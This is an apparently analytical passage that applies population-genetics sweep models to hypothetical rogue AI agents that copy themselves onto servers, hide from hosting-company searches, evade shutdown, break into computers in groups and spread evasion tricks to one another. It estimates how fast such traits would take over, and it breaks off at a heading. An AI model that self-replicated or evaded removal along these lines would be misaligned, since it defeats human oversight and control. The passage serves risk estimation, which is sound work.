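With 1,000 agents and s = 0.001, the logistic estimate, (2/s)·ln(N), gives 13,816 generations, which is too long. A neutral variant, which has no advantage, can also take over by luck, and in the Wright–Fisher model it needs about 2N generations when it does, or 2,000 here. If the logistic estimate were right, an advantage would make a successful sweep take about seven times as long.

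The estimate fails because it accounts only for spread by selection, which in this population is too weak to outweigh drift. The corrected formula, (2/s)·ln(sN), also fails because sN is 1 here, so the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a sweep time of zero.

Runge, Liehrmann and Spinga (2022), in *Exponential Integral Solutions for Fixation Time in Wright-Fisher Model With Selection*, give a solution that includes drift throughout the sweep. For these values it yields about 1,900 generations, so the advantage shortens a successful sweep by only about 5%. In the Moran model, where drift is twice as strong, a neutral variant takes 999 generations and the favoured one about 990. The formulas for 1,000 agents in the Moran model compare as follows, with the average calculated from the exact expression that Eriksson and colleagues derived:

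| s | N·s | (2/s)·ln(N) | (2/s)·ln(sN) | Average in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 138 | 92 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1,382 | 461 | about 550 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 13,816 | 0 | about 990 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | undefined | 999 |

The formula (2/s)·ln(sN) should therefore be used only when N·s is much greater than 1. Boenkost and colleagues also require s to be much less than 1. Eriksson and colleagues found that their formula, which includes Euler's constant, breaks down only when N·s falls to about 2. The version without the constant needs a larger N·s, and in the table it is 16% too low at N·s = 10. The plain logistic estimate is accurate only when ln(1/s) is small compared with ln(N), which is a much stricter condition.

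The corrected formula needs a population of a few hundred agents when the advantage is 10%, and tens of thousands when it is 0.1%. Runge and colleagues complain that most papers treat N and s separately and overlook the role of their product. If copying is very uneven, drift is stronger and the population must be larger still. With a variance in copying of 10, the population would have to be five times as large for selection to be as strong relative to drift as in the Moran model.

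When N·s is near 1, selection has little influence on which type takes over. In the Moran model with 1,000 agents, a neutral variant has a 0.1% chance of taking over. An advantage of 0.1% raises that chance to 0.16%, and an equal disadvantage lowers it to 0.06%. Hathcock and Strogatz point out that successful sweeps of the better and the worse variant would have the same distribution of durations. The worse variant succeeds only through exceptional luck, and it has to spread about as quickly as a variant with the corresponding advantage.

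## Changing advantage, generation time and population size

The calculations so far assume that the variant's advantage, the length of a generation and the number of agents stay constant throughout the sweep. All three would probably change in a population that was still spreading to new machines while hosting companies tried to remove it. The arithmetic is still manageable using the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), because a change in conditions alters only how far they move in the next generation.

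### Adding up a changing advantage

With a constant advantage s, the log-odds rise by s each generation, and a sweep takes about (2/s)·ln(N) generations. If s changes, each generation adds its own value of s to the log-odds. They still start at −ln(N − 1) and end at +ln(N − 1), so the variant reaches near-fixation when the sum of its advantages over the generations reaches about 2·ln(N). For a million agents, that sum is 27.6, and a sum of 18.4 is enough for a 99% share.

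Suppose s is 0.2 for the first 100 generations, then drops to 0.05 because hosting companies learn to recognise the variant. The first 100 generations contribute 20 of the required 27.6. The remaining 7.6 takes another 153 generations, so the sweep lasts 253 generations.

Generations in which the variant does worse than the resident count as negative. If all agents copy themselves at the same time, the odds multiply by 1 + s each generation, so the sum should use ln(1 + s) rather than s. This matters when s varies widely. A variant that leaves 50% more copies than the resident in one generation and 30% fewer in the next has an average s of 0.1. Its odds multiply by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 every two generations, and a sweep through a million agents takes about 1,130 generations, compared with 290 for a steady 10%. If it leaves 35% fewer copies in the bad generations instead of 30%, its odds multiply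 by 0.975 every two generations and it declines, although its average s is still positive.

*Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* (Danino and Shnerb, 2017) combines swings of this kind with drift. In its model, two agents picked at random compete, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. A variant beats a resident with probability 1/2 + s/4, where s jumps at random between a high and a low value. As the population size N grows, the average length of a successful sweep approaches (2/s₀)·ln(N), where s₀ is the advantage averaged over time on a logarithmic scale. The summed-advantage rule therefore still holds when drift is included, but the approach to this limit can be slow.

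If a variant's advantage in a population of a million agents averages 0.1 but switches between 0.4 and −0.2 about every ten generations, Danino and Shnerb's formulas give it an 8% chance of success, compared with 9.5% for a steady 0.1 in the same model. The variant must reach around 200 agents before selection outweighs bad luck, compared with ten under a steady advantage. But successful sweeps take about 180 generations on average, compared with about 240 under a steady advantage. They are shorter because variants that succeed tend to have met a run of good conditions.

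Swings matter even more when the advantage averages zero. If it switches as before, but between +0.3 and −0.3, a variant takes over in 1.4% of cases, and does so in about 250 generations. Without the swings, it would take over in one case in a million, and would need about a million generations. One type of agent could therefore replace another fairly quickly without any lasting advantage, because conditions happened to suit it.

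These formulas assume that conditions change several times during a sweep. In the example with an average of 0.1, if good conditions lasted longer than about 35 generations, a variant could spread through most of the population before conditions worsened, and the long-run average would be the wrong number to use.

### An advantage that shrinks as the variant spreads

The advantage may also depend on the variant's own share. A variant that moves into servers abandoned by residents, for example, will find fewer of them as residents become scarce. In the simplest case the advantage is proportional to the residents' share:

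s(x) = s₀·(1 − x).

The share then rises at the rate s₀·x·(1 − x)², and the time from a share of x₀ to a share of x₁ is

(1/s₀)·[change in log-odds + 1/(1 − x₁) − 1/(1 − x₀)].

The two extra terms are negligible while the variant is rare and enormous when residents are. For a million agents and s₀ = 0.1, ignoring chance:

| Variant's share | Constant advantage | Advantage that shrinks |
|---|---|---|
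| 50% | 138 generations | 148 generations |
| 90% | 160 | 250 |
| 99% | 184 | 1,174 |
| All but one agent | 276 | 10 million |

The two cases look nearly the same during the first half of the sweep and diverge once the variant exceeds 50% of the population. Measuring s while the variant is rare therefore gives little information about how long the residents will last.

The figure of ten million generations is wrong, because it leaves out chance just where chance matters most. Once a few thousand residents remain, their disadvantage is so slight that random losses finish them off much sooner than selection would. Ewing, Hermisson and colleagues (2010), in *Selective sweeps for recessive alleles and for other modes of dominance*, solved the equivalent problem for sexual populations. The advantage of a fully dominant gene fades in exactly this way, since the last copies of the old gene sit mostly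 in individuals that also carry the new one. Converted to agents, their result for the average length of the whole sweep in the Wright–Fisher model is about

2.78·√(N/s₀) + (3/(2s₀))·ln(N·s₀).

This gives roughly 9,000 generations in the example, with a standard deviation of more than 4,000. In the Moran model the average is about 6,400. The time now grows with the square root of N instead of its logarithm, so a population 100 times larger takes nearly ten times as long to lose its last resident.

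Ewing and colleagues concentrated on the opposite case, in which the advantage grows with the variant's share, as it would if copies of the variant helped only one another. A lone copy gets no help, so with s(x) = s₀·x and the same numbers, it succeeds about once in 2,800 attempts, compared with nearly one in five for a constant advantage of 0.1 in the Wright–Fisher model. A successful sweep takes about 6,700 generations, most of them at shares well below 1%. The deterministic calculation again gives about ten million generations.

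A variant's advantage can also shrink to zero before the variant has taken over, leaving both types in place. This might happen if hosting companies always searched for the more common type. Naugler (2010) suggested in *Population genetics of cancer cell clones* that this kind of selection might explain tumours that keep two distinct cell types, such as synovial sarcomas. Chance would eventually remove one type of agent, but (2/s)·ln(N) does not estimate how long that would take.

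Changing conditions can end coexistence between two types. *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments* (2014) models an environment that switches between a state that favours coexistence and one that favours whichever type is already common. Successful takeovers are slow when the environment is mostly in the first state and quick when it is mostly in the second. In the paper's example, a new type is most likely to take over when the environment switches in both directions at about the same intermediate rate.

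### Generations and growth rates

If every agent copies itself at the same moment, the odds climb from 1/(N − 1) to N − 1 by multiplying by 1 + s each generation. After T generations,

(1 + s)^T = (N − 1)²,

and taking logarithms gives, for a large population,

T = 2·ln(N)/ln(1 + s).

For a million agents and s = 0.1, this gives the 290 generations stated earlier, compared with 276 from the logistic equation. With s = 1, meaning that the variant leaves twice as many copies as the resident, the spread takes 40 generations instead of 28. The logistic equation gives shorter times because it assumes that each new copy starts making copies at once instead of waiting for the next generation, much as interest grows faster when compounded continuously than when compounded annually.

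Naugler tabulated both versions for competing lines of cancer cells. At an advantage of s = 0.1, going from 1% to 99% takes 96 generations if generations are separate and 92 if they overlap. At s = 1, it takes 13 and 9 generations, respectively. Naugler considers the two versions similar enough for practical purposes, which is fair for small advantages. But one program could have a large advantage over another, and at s = 1 the version with separate generations gives a time more than 40% longer.

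Rogue agents would copy themselves at all hours, so growth rates per day suit them better than separate generations. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* gives the derivation for two cell lines that grow exponentially without affecting each other. If the variant grows at rate r_v and the resident at rate r_r, the logarithm of the ratio of their numbers is its starting value plus (r_v − r_r)·t. The log-odds therefore rise by r_v − r_r per day, and the sweep takes

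2·ln(N)/(r_v − r_r) days.

Multiplying the difference in growth rates by the length of a generation gives the advantage per generation. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, recommends this conversion because many experimenters had instead divided one growth rate by the other. That ratio does not determine how fast shares change. For cells that divide in two and do not die, using the ratio minus one as s overstates selection per generation by a factor of 1/ln(2), or about 1.44.

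Applied to agents, the mistake can cost a year. Suppose that residents double every three days, a growth rate of ln(2)/3 = 0.231 per day, and that random losses, equally likely for both types, keep the population at a million. A report that a variant is "10% faster" could mean at least three things:

| Meaning of "10% faster" | Difference in growth rates, per day | Sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more copies per doubling period | 0.0318 | 870 days |
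| Doubling time 10% shorter | 0.0257 | 1,076 days |
| Growth rate 10% higher | 0.0231 | 1,196 days |

Reading the last of these as s = 0.1 and multiplying 276 generations by three days would give 829 days, which is about a year too short.

Shutdowns add a further ambiguity, since a growth rate is the rate of copying minus the rate of loss. Residents could also reach 0.231 per day by starting 0.5 copies per agent and losing 0.269 agents per agent each day. A variant that started copies 10% more often would then gain 0.05 per day and finish its sweep in 553 days. When more agents are lost and replaced, a small percentage increase in copying adds more relative to net growth. If residents are dying out, their growth rate is negative and the ratio of the variant's growth rate to theirs is meaningless, but the difference between the two rates still measures the variant's advantage.

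Six of the nine articles that Chevin reviewed gave only ratios, so readers could not recover the selection coefficient from the published figures. A useful measurement of competing agents would have to include both growth rates, or one of them and the difference.

If the variant copies itself sooner than the resident, Chevin uses the resident's generation time to describe how fast the variant's share rises, but the variant's own generation time to calculate its chance of surviving. That chance depends on how many copies an agent leaves in its lifetime, while the speed of the sweep depends on both that number and how early the agent leaves them.

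The length of a generation can also change as a population evolves. *Microbial populations under selection* (2020) treats a generation as one cycle in which a population regrows by a fixed factor. Fitter residents regrow sooner, which shortens the cycle, so a variant with the same lead in growth rate gains less per cycle. If purges repeatedly cut an agent population to a hundredth of its size, residents that doubled every three days would recover in 20 days. A variant that grew faster by 0.0231 per day would add 0.46 to its log-odds in that time. If the residents grew twice as fast, they would recover in ten days, and the same lead would add only 0.23.

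### Sweeps in a growing population

The derivation from growth rates does not require N to stay constant. The variant's share of a growing population follows the same S-shaped curve as long as the difference between the two growth rates stays constant. However, the population may run out of room to grow long before the variant's share has risen much.

In a population of 1,000 agents, a single variant has a share of 0.1%. If residents double every generation and the variant leaves 10% more copies, the variant multiplies by 2.2. After ten generations there are about a million residents and 2,656 copies of the variant, so its share has risen only to 0.26%. At this rate, the variant would need more than 70 generations to reach half the population, which by then would exceed 10^24 agents.

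The population can grow a great deal while the variant's share changes little, because both types are multiplying quickly and the variant only slightly faster. If the residents multiply by a factor F, the variant's odds multiply by F^g, where g is the proportional excess in its growth rate. In the example g is ln(1.1)/ln(2), or 0.14, so a thousandfold expansion raises the odds by a factor of 2.6 and a millionfold expansion by only 6.7. If both types copy faster in the same proportion, the variant gains no more from the expansion, because the population also reaches its limit sooner.

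Tumours behave differently because g can be much larger. Bozic, Paterson and Waclaw (2019), in *On measuring selection in cancer from subclonal mutation frequencies*, modelled tumours whose cells divide 0.14 times a day but die almost as often, leaving a net growth rate of 0.01 per day. Because this rate is so low, a small change in division or death can raise it by 30% or 70%. With g = 0.7, a billionfold expansion multiplies the odds by two million. In their model, the favoured mutation's share is near zero while the tumour is small and near 100% when it is large. The chance of finding that share between 20% and 80% was below 60% for every realistic combination of values they tried. If a population of agents lost many members while it expanded, a variant could likewise go from apparently absent to dominant between two surveys.

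A variant that arises early, while the population is small, starts with a larger share of it, such as one agent in a thousand rather than one in a million. If the population in the example stops growing after ten generations and agents keep replacing one another, the variant needs 111 more generations to reach 99%. A variant that first appears as a single agent in the full population needs 193. In the tumour simulations of *Robust RNA-based in situ mutation detection delineates colorectal cancer subclonal evolution*, lineages that became large had likewise arisen early or had a large advantage.

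Growth also makes new variants less likely to die out by chance. In the Moran model, where population size is constant, a variant with a 10% advantage has about a 9% chance of taking over. If residents instead make two copies for every agent they lose, and the variant makes 2.2, its lineage has a 1 − 1/2.2, or 55%, chance of surviving while growth continues. If no agents are lost, the variant cannot die out. A growing population therefore keeps many variants that a stable one would lose, though most stay rare until growth ends.

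Once a population reaches its maximum size, whether the faster-copying type keeps spreading depends on turnover. Bozic and colleagues also modelled growth that slows to a halt at a maximum size. The same crowding factor slowed both types, so they stopped growing together and the favoured type's share stopped rising before it reached 100%. Chevin describes the same effect. If both types have the same maximum, s falls to zero as the population reaches it. Agents that filled every available server and were never shut down would stay in the proportions they had reached. Bozic and colleagues note that competition could resume if cells kept dying and being replaced. By the same reasoning, a hosting company that shut down agents at random, without finding them all, would free places that the faster-copying type could fill.

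A type of agent can grow in number while its share of the population falls. In the expansion from 1,000 agents, the residents' share dropped slightly while their number rose a thousandfold. Even a variant with a 10% disadvantage would have grown from one agent to 357, though its share would have fallen from 0.1% to 0.03%. For anyone worried about what a type of agent can do, its numbers therefore matter as well as its share.

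When residents begin to decline depends on how fast the whole population grows. If new servers allow 5% more agents each generation and s is 0.1, residents keep increasing until the variant makes up half the population. If the number of agents grows by more than 10% per generation, residents never decline, even as their share approaches zero. Near-fixation is therefore a poor end point for a growing population. With a million agents at the start and growth of 5% per generation, the variant still reaches 99% in 184 generations, but the time until one resident is left doubles to 553 generations, from 276 without growth.

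A variant can change the population size as it spreads. If it needed a tenth of the memory, ten copies could run where one resident had. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, simulated populations whose size depended in several ways on the variant's share. When selection was strong relative to drift, the length of a sweep depended only on the population size before and after it, not on how the size changed in between, because population size affects the timing mainly while one of the types is rare.

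Boenkost and colleagues' estimate of (2/s)·ln(sN) can be adapted to a change in population size by using the old size for the half of the sweep when variants are rare and the new size for the half when residents are rare. For s = 0.1 and a population that rises from 100,000 to a million, the estimate is 92 + 115 = 207 generations. A constant population would take 184 generations at the smaller size and 230 at the larger. Joshi and colleagues found that changes in population size had bigger effects on the chance of success, but only in populations too small for selection to dominate throughout.

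Fluctuations in population size can favour one type. According to *Fitness in time-dependent environments includes a geometric contribution* (2011), if two types have the same average fitness, the one that grows faster while the environment's capacity is rising has an advantage over the one that does better while capacity is falling. A variant that quickly occupies new servers after a purge could therefore spread even if its measured advantage averaged zero over good and bad periods. The summed-advantage rule still applies, but only to the advantage the variant actually had in each generation as the population rose and fell.

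### Growth that depends on the number of agents

So far the number of agents has affected growth only by using up room. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, argue that it could also speed growth up, because agents that work together may be better at breaking into computers. In their model, N agents make one joint attempt at a time to obtain more computing resources. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. A fraction μ of agents is lost during each attempt. Expected growth per agent is then

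κ·p(N) − μ.

In one model, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by the same percentage. In the main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20%, and each doubling cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. The population shrinks if it has fewer than about 463 agents and grows if it has more. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect. If agents made their attempts independently, there would be no such threshold, and growth would depend only on each agent's ability.

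When Crawley and Tanaka modeled crowding by assuming that coordination takes so much effort that large groups do less useful work, the population grew only at sizes between about 761 and 2,610 agents. They present the model as a framework, not a forecast, and there is little evidence for its main component, the effect of teamwork. They fitted this effect to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on benchmarks that do not involve adding agents to a population. On the benchmark for exploiting software vulnerabilities, the fitted strength of the effect varied almost threefold with the AI model's reasoning setting. Over that range, the threshold in the main example would move from about 90 agents to about 1,800.

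The model explains why growth would depend on N, but does not by itself explain why s would. Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of agent types fixed as the population changes, which rules out a sweep. A variant is easy to add if it joins the same attempts as the residents, and the effect of N on s then depends on the source of the variant's advantage. If the variant loses fewer agents, its advantage per attempt is the same at any population size, because p(N) affects both types equally and cancels out. If it adds 10% more agents after each success, its advantage per attempt is 0.1·κ·p(N), which rises with the population. With κ = 1, that advantage is 0.02 at the threshold of 463 agents and 0.039 at a million, so the variant would spread almost twice as fast per attempt in the larger population.

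The same variant would lower the threshold for growth from 463 agents to about 244 in a population made up entirely of variants, so 300 variants would grow in number while 300 residents would shrink. A single variant among 300 residents would probably spread too slowly to stop the decline. It would need about 300 attempts to reach half the population even if its initial advantage held, but the population would fall below 244 agents within about 14 attempts, and both types would shrink from then on.

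## Repeated mutation and competing variants

Every sweep so far has begun with a single agent that already had the favoured change, and no other agent has made the same change or a better one. In software, either assumption can fail. A difficult change may take a long time to appear, an easy one may appear in hundreds of agents at once, and new variants may arise that compete with the first. How often these things happen depends on the mutation rate, u, the chance per agent per generation that a copy acquires the favoured change through error or deliberate editing.

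### The wait for a successful variant

A population of N residents produces N·u new variants per generation. If each survives its early period with probability P, the average wait for a successful one is 1/(N·u·P) generations. In the Moran model, P is s/(1 + s). With a million agents, u = 10⁻⁷ and s = 0.1, a new variant appears about once every ten generations and one in 11 succeeds, so the average wait is 110 generations. The sweep then takes about 242 more generations.

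The wait is much less predictable than the sweep, with a standard deviation of 110 generations compared with 18. It lasts less than 12 generations about 10% of the time and more than 330 generations about 5% of the time. If copying were so uneven that only 2% of variants survived, the average wait would rise to 500 generations.

Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber (2008), in *The pattern of genetic hitchhiking under recurrent mutation*, derived the same division into a wait and a sweep for a population in which the favoured change keeps arising. They start timing the sweep at the last moment when the population contains no variants. If new variants are infrequent, the average sweep is about as long as with a single founder. Later arrivals speed up the spread once the variant is common, but they also lengthen the average sweep by sustaining some slow-starting variants that would otherwise have died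 out, and the two effects cancel.

Population size affects the wait far more than it affects the sweep. With 10,000 agents instead of a million, the sweep shortens to about 150 generations, but the average wait grows to 11,000 generations. In this example, the smaller population therefore takes about 30 times as long to change, even though the formula (2/s)·ln(N), which covers only the sweep, gives a shorter time for smaller populations.

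A change starts spreading immediately if some agents already have it when conditions begin to favour it. Pontz, Stana and Ram (2023), in *Fixation probability and fixation time under strong recurrent mutation*, point out that the share of the population with a previously harmful trait would have been roughly the mutation rate, u, divided by the trait's disadvantage. Suppose that moving to a new server every day reduces the number of copies an agent makes by 1%, and that agents take up the habit at a rate of 10⁻⁶. About 100 agents in a million would then have it. If hosting companies began searches that gave those agents a 10% advantage, the habit would spread to half the population in 92 generations.

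### When many agents make the same change

If the change is easy to make, residents keep turning into variants throughout the sweep. A fraction u of them does so each generation, which adds u·(1 − x) to the logistic equation:

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x) + u·(1 − x) = (1 − x)·(s·x + u).

Starting with no variants at all, the time to reach a share of x is

t = ln[(1 + s·x/u)/(1 − x)]/(s + u),

and the time to reach half the population is ln(2 + s/u)/(s + u).

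With a selective advantage of s = 0.1 and a mutation rate of u = 0.001 per generation, the variant reaches half the population in 46 generations, compared with 138 for a variant that starts as one agent in a million and spreads by selection alone. A million residents produce 1,000 variants in the first generation. Mutation contributes more than selection until the variant's share reaches u/s, or 1%, which takes seven generations instead of 92. Selection contributes more after that, and the variant reaches 99% in 91 generations instead of 184.

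The population size, N, does not appear in the formula, because a population ten times as large also produces ten times as many variants. It still affects how long the last resident survives. It also determines whether the equation applies, since the equation treats a tenth of a variant per generation as a steady trickle, when in reality nothing happens for several generations and then one agent changes. The last column of this table allows for chance by adapting Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber's formula to the Moran model, for a million agents and s = 0.1:

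| u | New variants per generation at the start | Generations to 50%, from the equation | Generations to 50%, with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 46 | 46 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 69 | 69 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 92 | 93 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 115 | 121 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 138 | about 230 |

The equation is therefore accurate when the population produces several variants per generation, but it predicts far too short a time when the population produces fewer than one. Pontz and colleagues found a similar boundary in the Wright–Fisher model. Once 2N·u reaches 1, the variant is certain to take over eventually, because new copies keep arising until some of them succeed. Above that boundary, the classical formula for a single founder overestimates the sweep time. With an advantage of 3%, a mutation rate of 10⁻⁷ and 100 million individuals, the formula gives 1,079 generations, compared with 961 when repeated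 mutation is included.

Repeated mutation can also spread a trait that selection does not favour. At u = 0.001, a change with no effect on copying would reach half the population in 693 generations if agents never undid it. A change that reduced copying by 10% would settle at about 1% of the population, because residents would keep making it as fast as selection removed it.

### Sweeps with several founders

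Biologists call a variant's takeover a hard sweep if every agent at the end descends from a single founder. In a soft sweep, the surviving variants descend from more than one founder, for instance because several agents independently acquired the same change. Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber measure the supply of new variants by θ, which is 2N·u in the Wright–Fisher model and N·u in the Moran model, where N is the population size and u is the mutation rate. They find that assuming a single founder is generally a good approximation when θ is below 0.01, and that soft sweeps become important as θ approaches 1. For a million agents in the Moran model, these values of θ correspond to mutation rates of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶.

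If two agents with the variant are picked at random after the sweep, their lines of descent, traced back, either meet in a common ancestor or reach two separate mutations. Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber's rates for these events imply that the mutations are separate with a probability of about θ/(1 + θ). With a million agents, that probability is 9% for u = 10⁻⁷, 50% for u = 10⁻⁶ and 99.9% for u = 0.001.

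A soft sweep preserves more of the population's variety because the traits that hitch-hike with the change come from several founders instead of one. If a thousand agents independently raised their copying budgets, each would pass on its own style and goals, so much of the original variety would survive even after every agent had the larger budget.

Each DNA letter mutates at a rate of only about 10⁻⁸ per generation, so soft sweeps in nature usually require a huge population or many mutations that produce the same result. For example, a fruit fly can lose its pigmentation through any mutation that disables the right gene, and humans evolved the ability to digest milk as adults several times. Many different sentences in an instruction file could likewise make an agent devote more resources to copying, so the value of u for a trait should include all of them.

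### Reversion

Agents can also lose a favoured change. A software update might restore the default instructions, or an agent might drop the relevant line when it summarises its memory. If each variant reverts with probability v per generation, and no resident makes the change again,

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x) − v·x.

The variant's share x stops growing when s·(1 − x) = v, which happens at x = 1 − v/s. With s = 0.1 and v = 0.001, the variant levels off near 99%, leaving about 10,000 residents in a population of a million. With v = 0.01, it levels off near 90%. If v is as large as s, reversion cancels the advantage and the variant cannot spread.

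Moderate reversion slows the early part of the sweep only slightly. With s = 0.1 and v = 0.01, a variant that starts as one agent in a million reaches half the population in 155 generations, compared with 138 without reversion. However, it never reaches 99%, so the time to near-fixation has no useful meaning. The average number of residents in a population of a million would fall to one only if v were no more than s/N, or 10⁻⁷.

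Changes in the favourable direction hardly raise this limit, because few residents are left to make them. Yuzbashyan, Feigel and Morozov (2026), in *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities*, use an equation in which mutation converts each type into the other at the same rate, μ:

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x) + μ·(1 − 2x).

With s = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, the variant settles at 99.01%, almost the same as with reversion alone. Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber leave reversion out of their model because, they reason, individuals that revert are less fit and so are unlikely to have descendants when the sweep ends. That is reasonable for DNA, where reversion is rare, but an automatic update could revert a large fraction of agents every generation.

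### Competition between different variants

So far, u has included only changes that produce one particular trait. Residents might also find other improvements, such as a cheaper hosting company or a better way to hide. Variants with these improvements compete with the first, and at most one can take over unless their advantages can be combined in one agent. This competition is called clonal interference. In 1998, Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski predicted how much it slows adaptation.

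The logistic curve gives the number of potential rivals. Residents make up half the population on average over a sweep of (2/s)·ln(N) generations, so they produce about u·N·ln(N)/s new variants, where u is now the combined rate of all changes with a comparable advantage. For a million agents, s = 0.1 and u = 10⁻⁶, that is 138 new variants, of which roughly 13 survive drift. The true number of survivors is somewhat lower because a variant that appears late competes with a population that has already improved.

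According to *The Accumulation of Beneficial Mutations and Convergence to a Poisson Process* (Udomchatpitak and Schweinsberg, 2024), u must be far below 1/(N·ln(N)) for interference to be negligible. This threshold is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for a million agents. It doesn't depend on the advantage s, because doubling s halves both the length of a sweep and the wait for the next successful variant. When s is small, the population may still contain many competing variants during a sweep, but the paper proves that they die out before becoming numerous enough to matter.

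*Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (2018) emphasises that at higher mutation rates, a variant that survives drift may still fail to become dominant. *Microbial populations under selection* gives a simple rule, refined from Gerrish and Lenski's. If a second variant that survives drift arises before the first has had time to become dominant, the one with the larger advantage wins. If their advantages are equal, the first wins.

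Hermann, González Casanova and colleagues (2024) represent this contest as a set of straight lines in *From clonal interference to Poissonian interacting trajectories*. On a logarithmic scale, the number of agents of each surviving type rises with a slope equal to its advantage over the dominant type. When a line reaches the top, its type becomes dominant, and every other line's slope falls by the slope the winning line had when it got there. They prove that this picture is correct for the Moran model in the limit of large population size N, provided that advantages do not shrink as N grows and about 1/ln(N) new mutations arise per generation in the whole population.

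Suppose that variant A, with an advantage of 0.1, appears in a population of a million. Fifty generations later, a resident produces variant B, with an advantage of 0.2. B takes 69 generations to become as numerous as the residents, so it reaches that point at generation 119, while A would have reached it at generation 138. A's share peaks at generation 119, at about 7%. It then falls by about 10% per generation, and A disappears about 120 generations after its peak.

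If B appears at generation 100 instead, A becomes dominant first. B has only about 2,000 agents when this happens, and its slope falls from 0.2 to 0.1 because it now has to compete with A. A peaks at 92% around generation 169, and B overtakes it at generation 200. A therefore completes a sweep if the threshold is 90%, but not if the threshold is near-fixation.

A rival with a slightly smaller advantage delays the better variant's takeover but does not prevent it. If variants with advantages of 0.10 and 0.09 start together, they displace the residents together, after which the better one has an advantage of only 0.01 over its rival. It takes about 460 generations to reach 99%, compared with 184 without the rival. If the two advantages are equal, only drift can eliminate one of the variants, over a time comparable to N generations.

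Interference can, however, speed the residents' decline. When B appears at generation 50, residents fall to half the population at about generation 118, 20 generations sooner than if A had spread alone. They also decline faster from then on. The time for a particular variant to take over and the time for the residents to disappear can therefore change in opposite directions.

Yuzbashyan and colleagues calculated the chance that a single newcomer takes over a population that already contains several competing types. That chance falls as the rivals' advantages increase, but it depends little on the number of rivals. Treating all the rivals as one type of average fitness overestimates the chance by up to about 10%, because the newcomer must beat the best of them, not just the average. These calculations used a population of 100 and small advantages. The series they rely on converges reliably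 only if the population size times the fitness gap between the best and worst types is no more than about 2.5. For a million agents, that means a gap of at most about 0.00025%.

Competing variants may also help one another. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) models two rising types that benefit from each other's presence while competing to take over. The partner's presence raises a type's chance of taking over if that type starts below half of the population, and lowers it if the type starts above half. Agents that find servers and agents that pay for them might have this kind of relationship.

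The straight-line picture is less certain for small advantages. Boenkost and colleagues conjecture that it still holds if each line starts and ends abruptly at about 1/s agents, as in a single sweep. As of November 2026, they had not proved this for several interacting sweeps.

### Combining two improvements

Clonal interference wastes improvements because, if B displaces A, the population loses A's improvement unless an agent with one change acquires the other. For example, an agent in A's lineage could make change B independently. This is more likely when A has more members, so A's improvement would be much more likely to survive if A had reached 92% of the population than if it had peaked at 7%.

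In sexual organisms, offspring can also inherit one mutation from each parent. Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, calculates how long the combined type takes to spread. In this calculation, a first mutation with an advantage of 0.1 is still spreading when a second, with an advantage of 0.2, arises in a different individual. The two types exchange genetic material at rate r, producing individuals with both mutations and a total advantage of 0.3. By the time these individuals become common, their main competitors carry only the second mutation, so their advantage over those competitors is only 0.1.

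With a population of 20,000 and r = 0.005, the combined type takes about 160 generations to take over if 0.7% of the population carries the first mutation when the second appears. An ordinary sweep with an advantage of 0.1 would take 198 generations. The combined type is faster because exchange keeps producing new copies of it, much as repeated mutation does. In this example, it is faster than the ordinary sweep as long as r exceeds about 0.00014. Interference is strongest when less than 10% of the population carries the first mutation, because few individuals can then pass it on.

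Agents could achieve the same result by copying a paragraph from another agent's instruction file. Even occasional copying would preserve improvements that would be lost if lineages stayed completely separate. The comparison is imperfect because genetic exchange can also separate two favourable mutations, while copying a paragraph need not remove anything.

### The spread of a lineage and the spread of a trait

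A lineage is one founder and its descendants. Many lineages can share a trait, such as a larger copying budget. The trait and a single lineage spread together when mutation is rare, but when mutation is common, the trait can spread widely without any lineage coming close to taking over. With a million agents, s = 0.1 and u = 0.001, the trait reaches half the population in 46 generations, yet the chance that two agents with the trait share a founder is about one in a thousand.

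Competition between lineages also does not hinder the spread of a trait they share. If several agents independently learn to evade the same search, their descendants compete for servers, but each lineage displaces agents that lack the skill. Hermann and colleagues point out that a newly dominant type need not descend from the previous one, so the order in which types became dominant does not show their ancestry.

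If agents edit themselves deliberately, the spread of the trait usually matters more than the spread of any one lineage. Many agents may run the same model, face the same problem and arrive at the same solution, which would make u far larger than it is for a mutation in DNA. An estimate of when most agents will evade shutdown therefore needs to include every agent that does so, regardless of descent. The spread of a single lineage still matters for anything unique to its founder, such as a hidden instruction or a piece of code that investigators could use to recognise its descendants.

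Deliberate editing also makes a constant u doubtful, because agents might learn of a change from one another. If each resident met one randomly chosen agent per generation and adopted its version of the trait one time in ten, but variants never switched back, the extra growth would be 0.1·x·(1 − x). This has the same form as selection, so it would raise the effective s from 0.1 to 0.2 and halve the time the trait needs to spread from one agent to half the population, from 138 generations to 69. A public post describing the change could spread the trait even faster. If 10% of agents adopted it immediately and no others did so later, selection with s = 0.1 would take the trait from 10% to 99% in 68 generations, whatever the size of the population.

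## Sweeps measured in microbes and digital organisms

Bacteria in a flask are a better test of the sweep formula than agents that learn from one another would be, because a trait could spread among such agents without its carriers leaving more copies. Experimenters also know roughly how many bacteria there are, can measure a variant's advantage in a separate trial, and can freeze samples to find out later which types were common. Self-copying computer programs allow similar tests in software.

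### Lenski's E. coli populations

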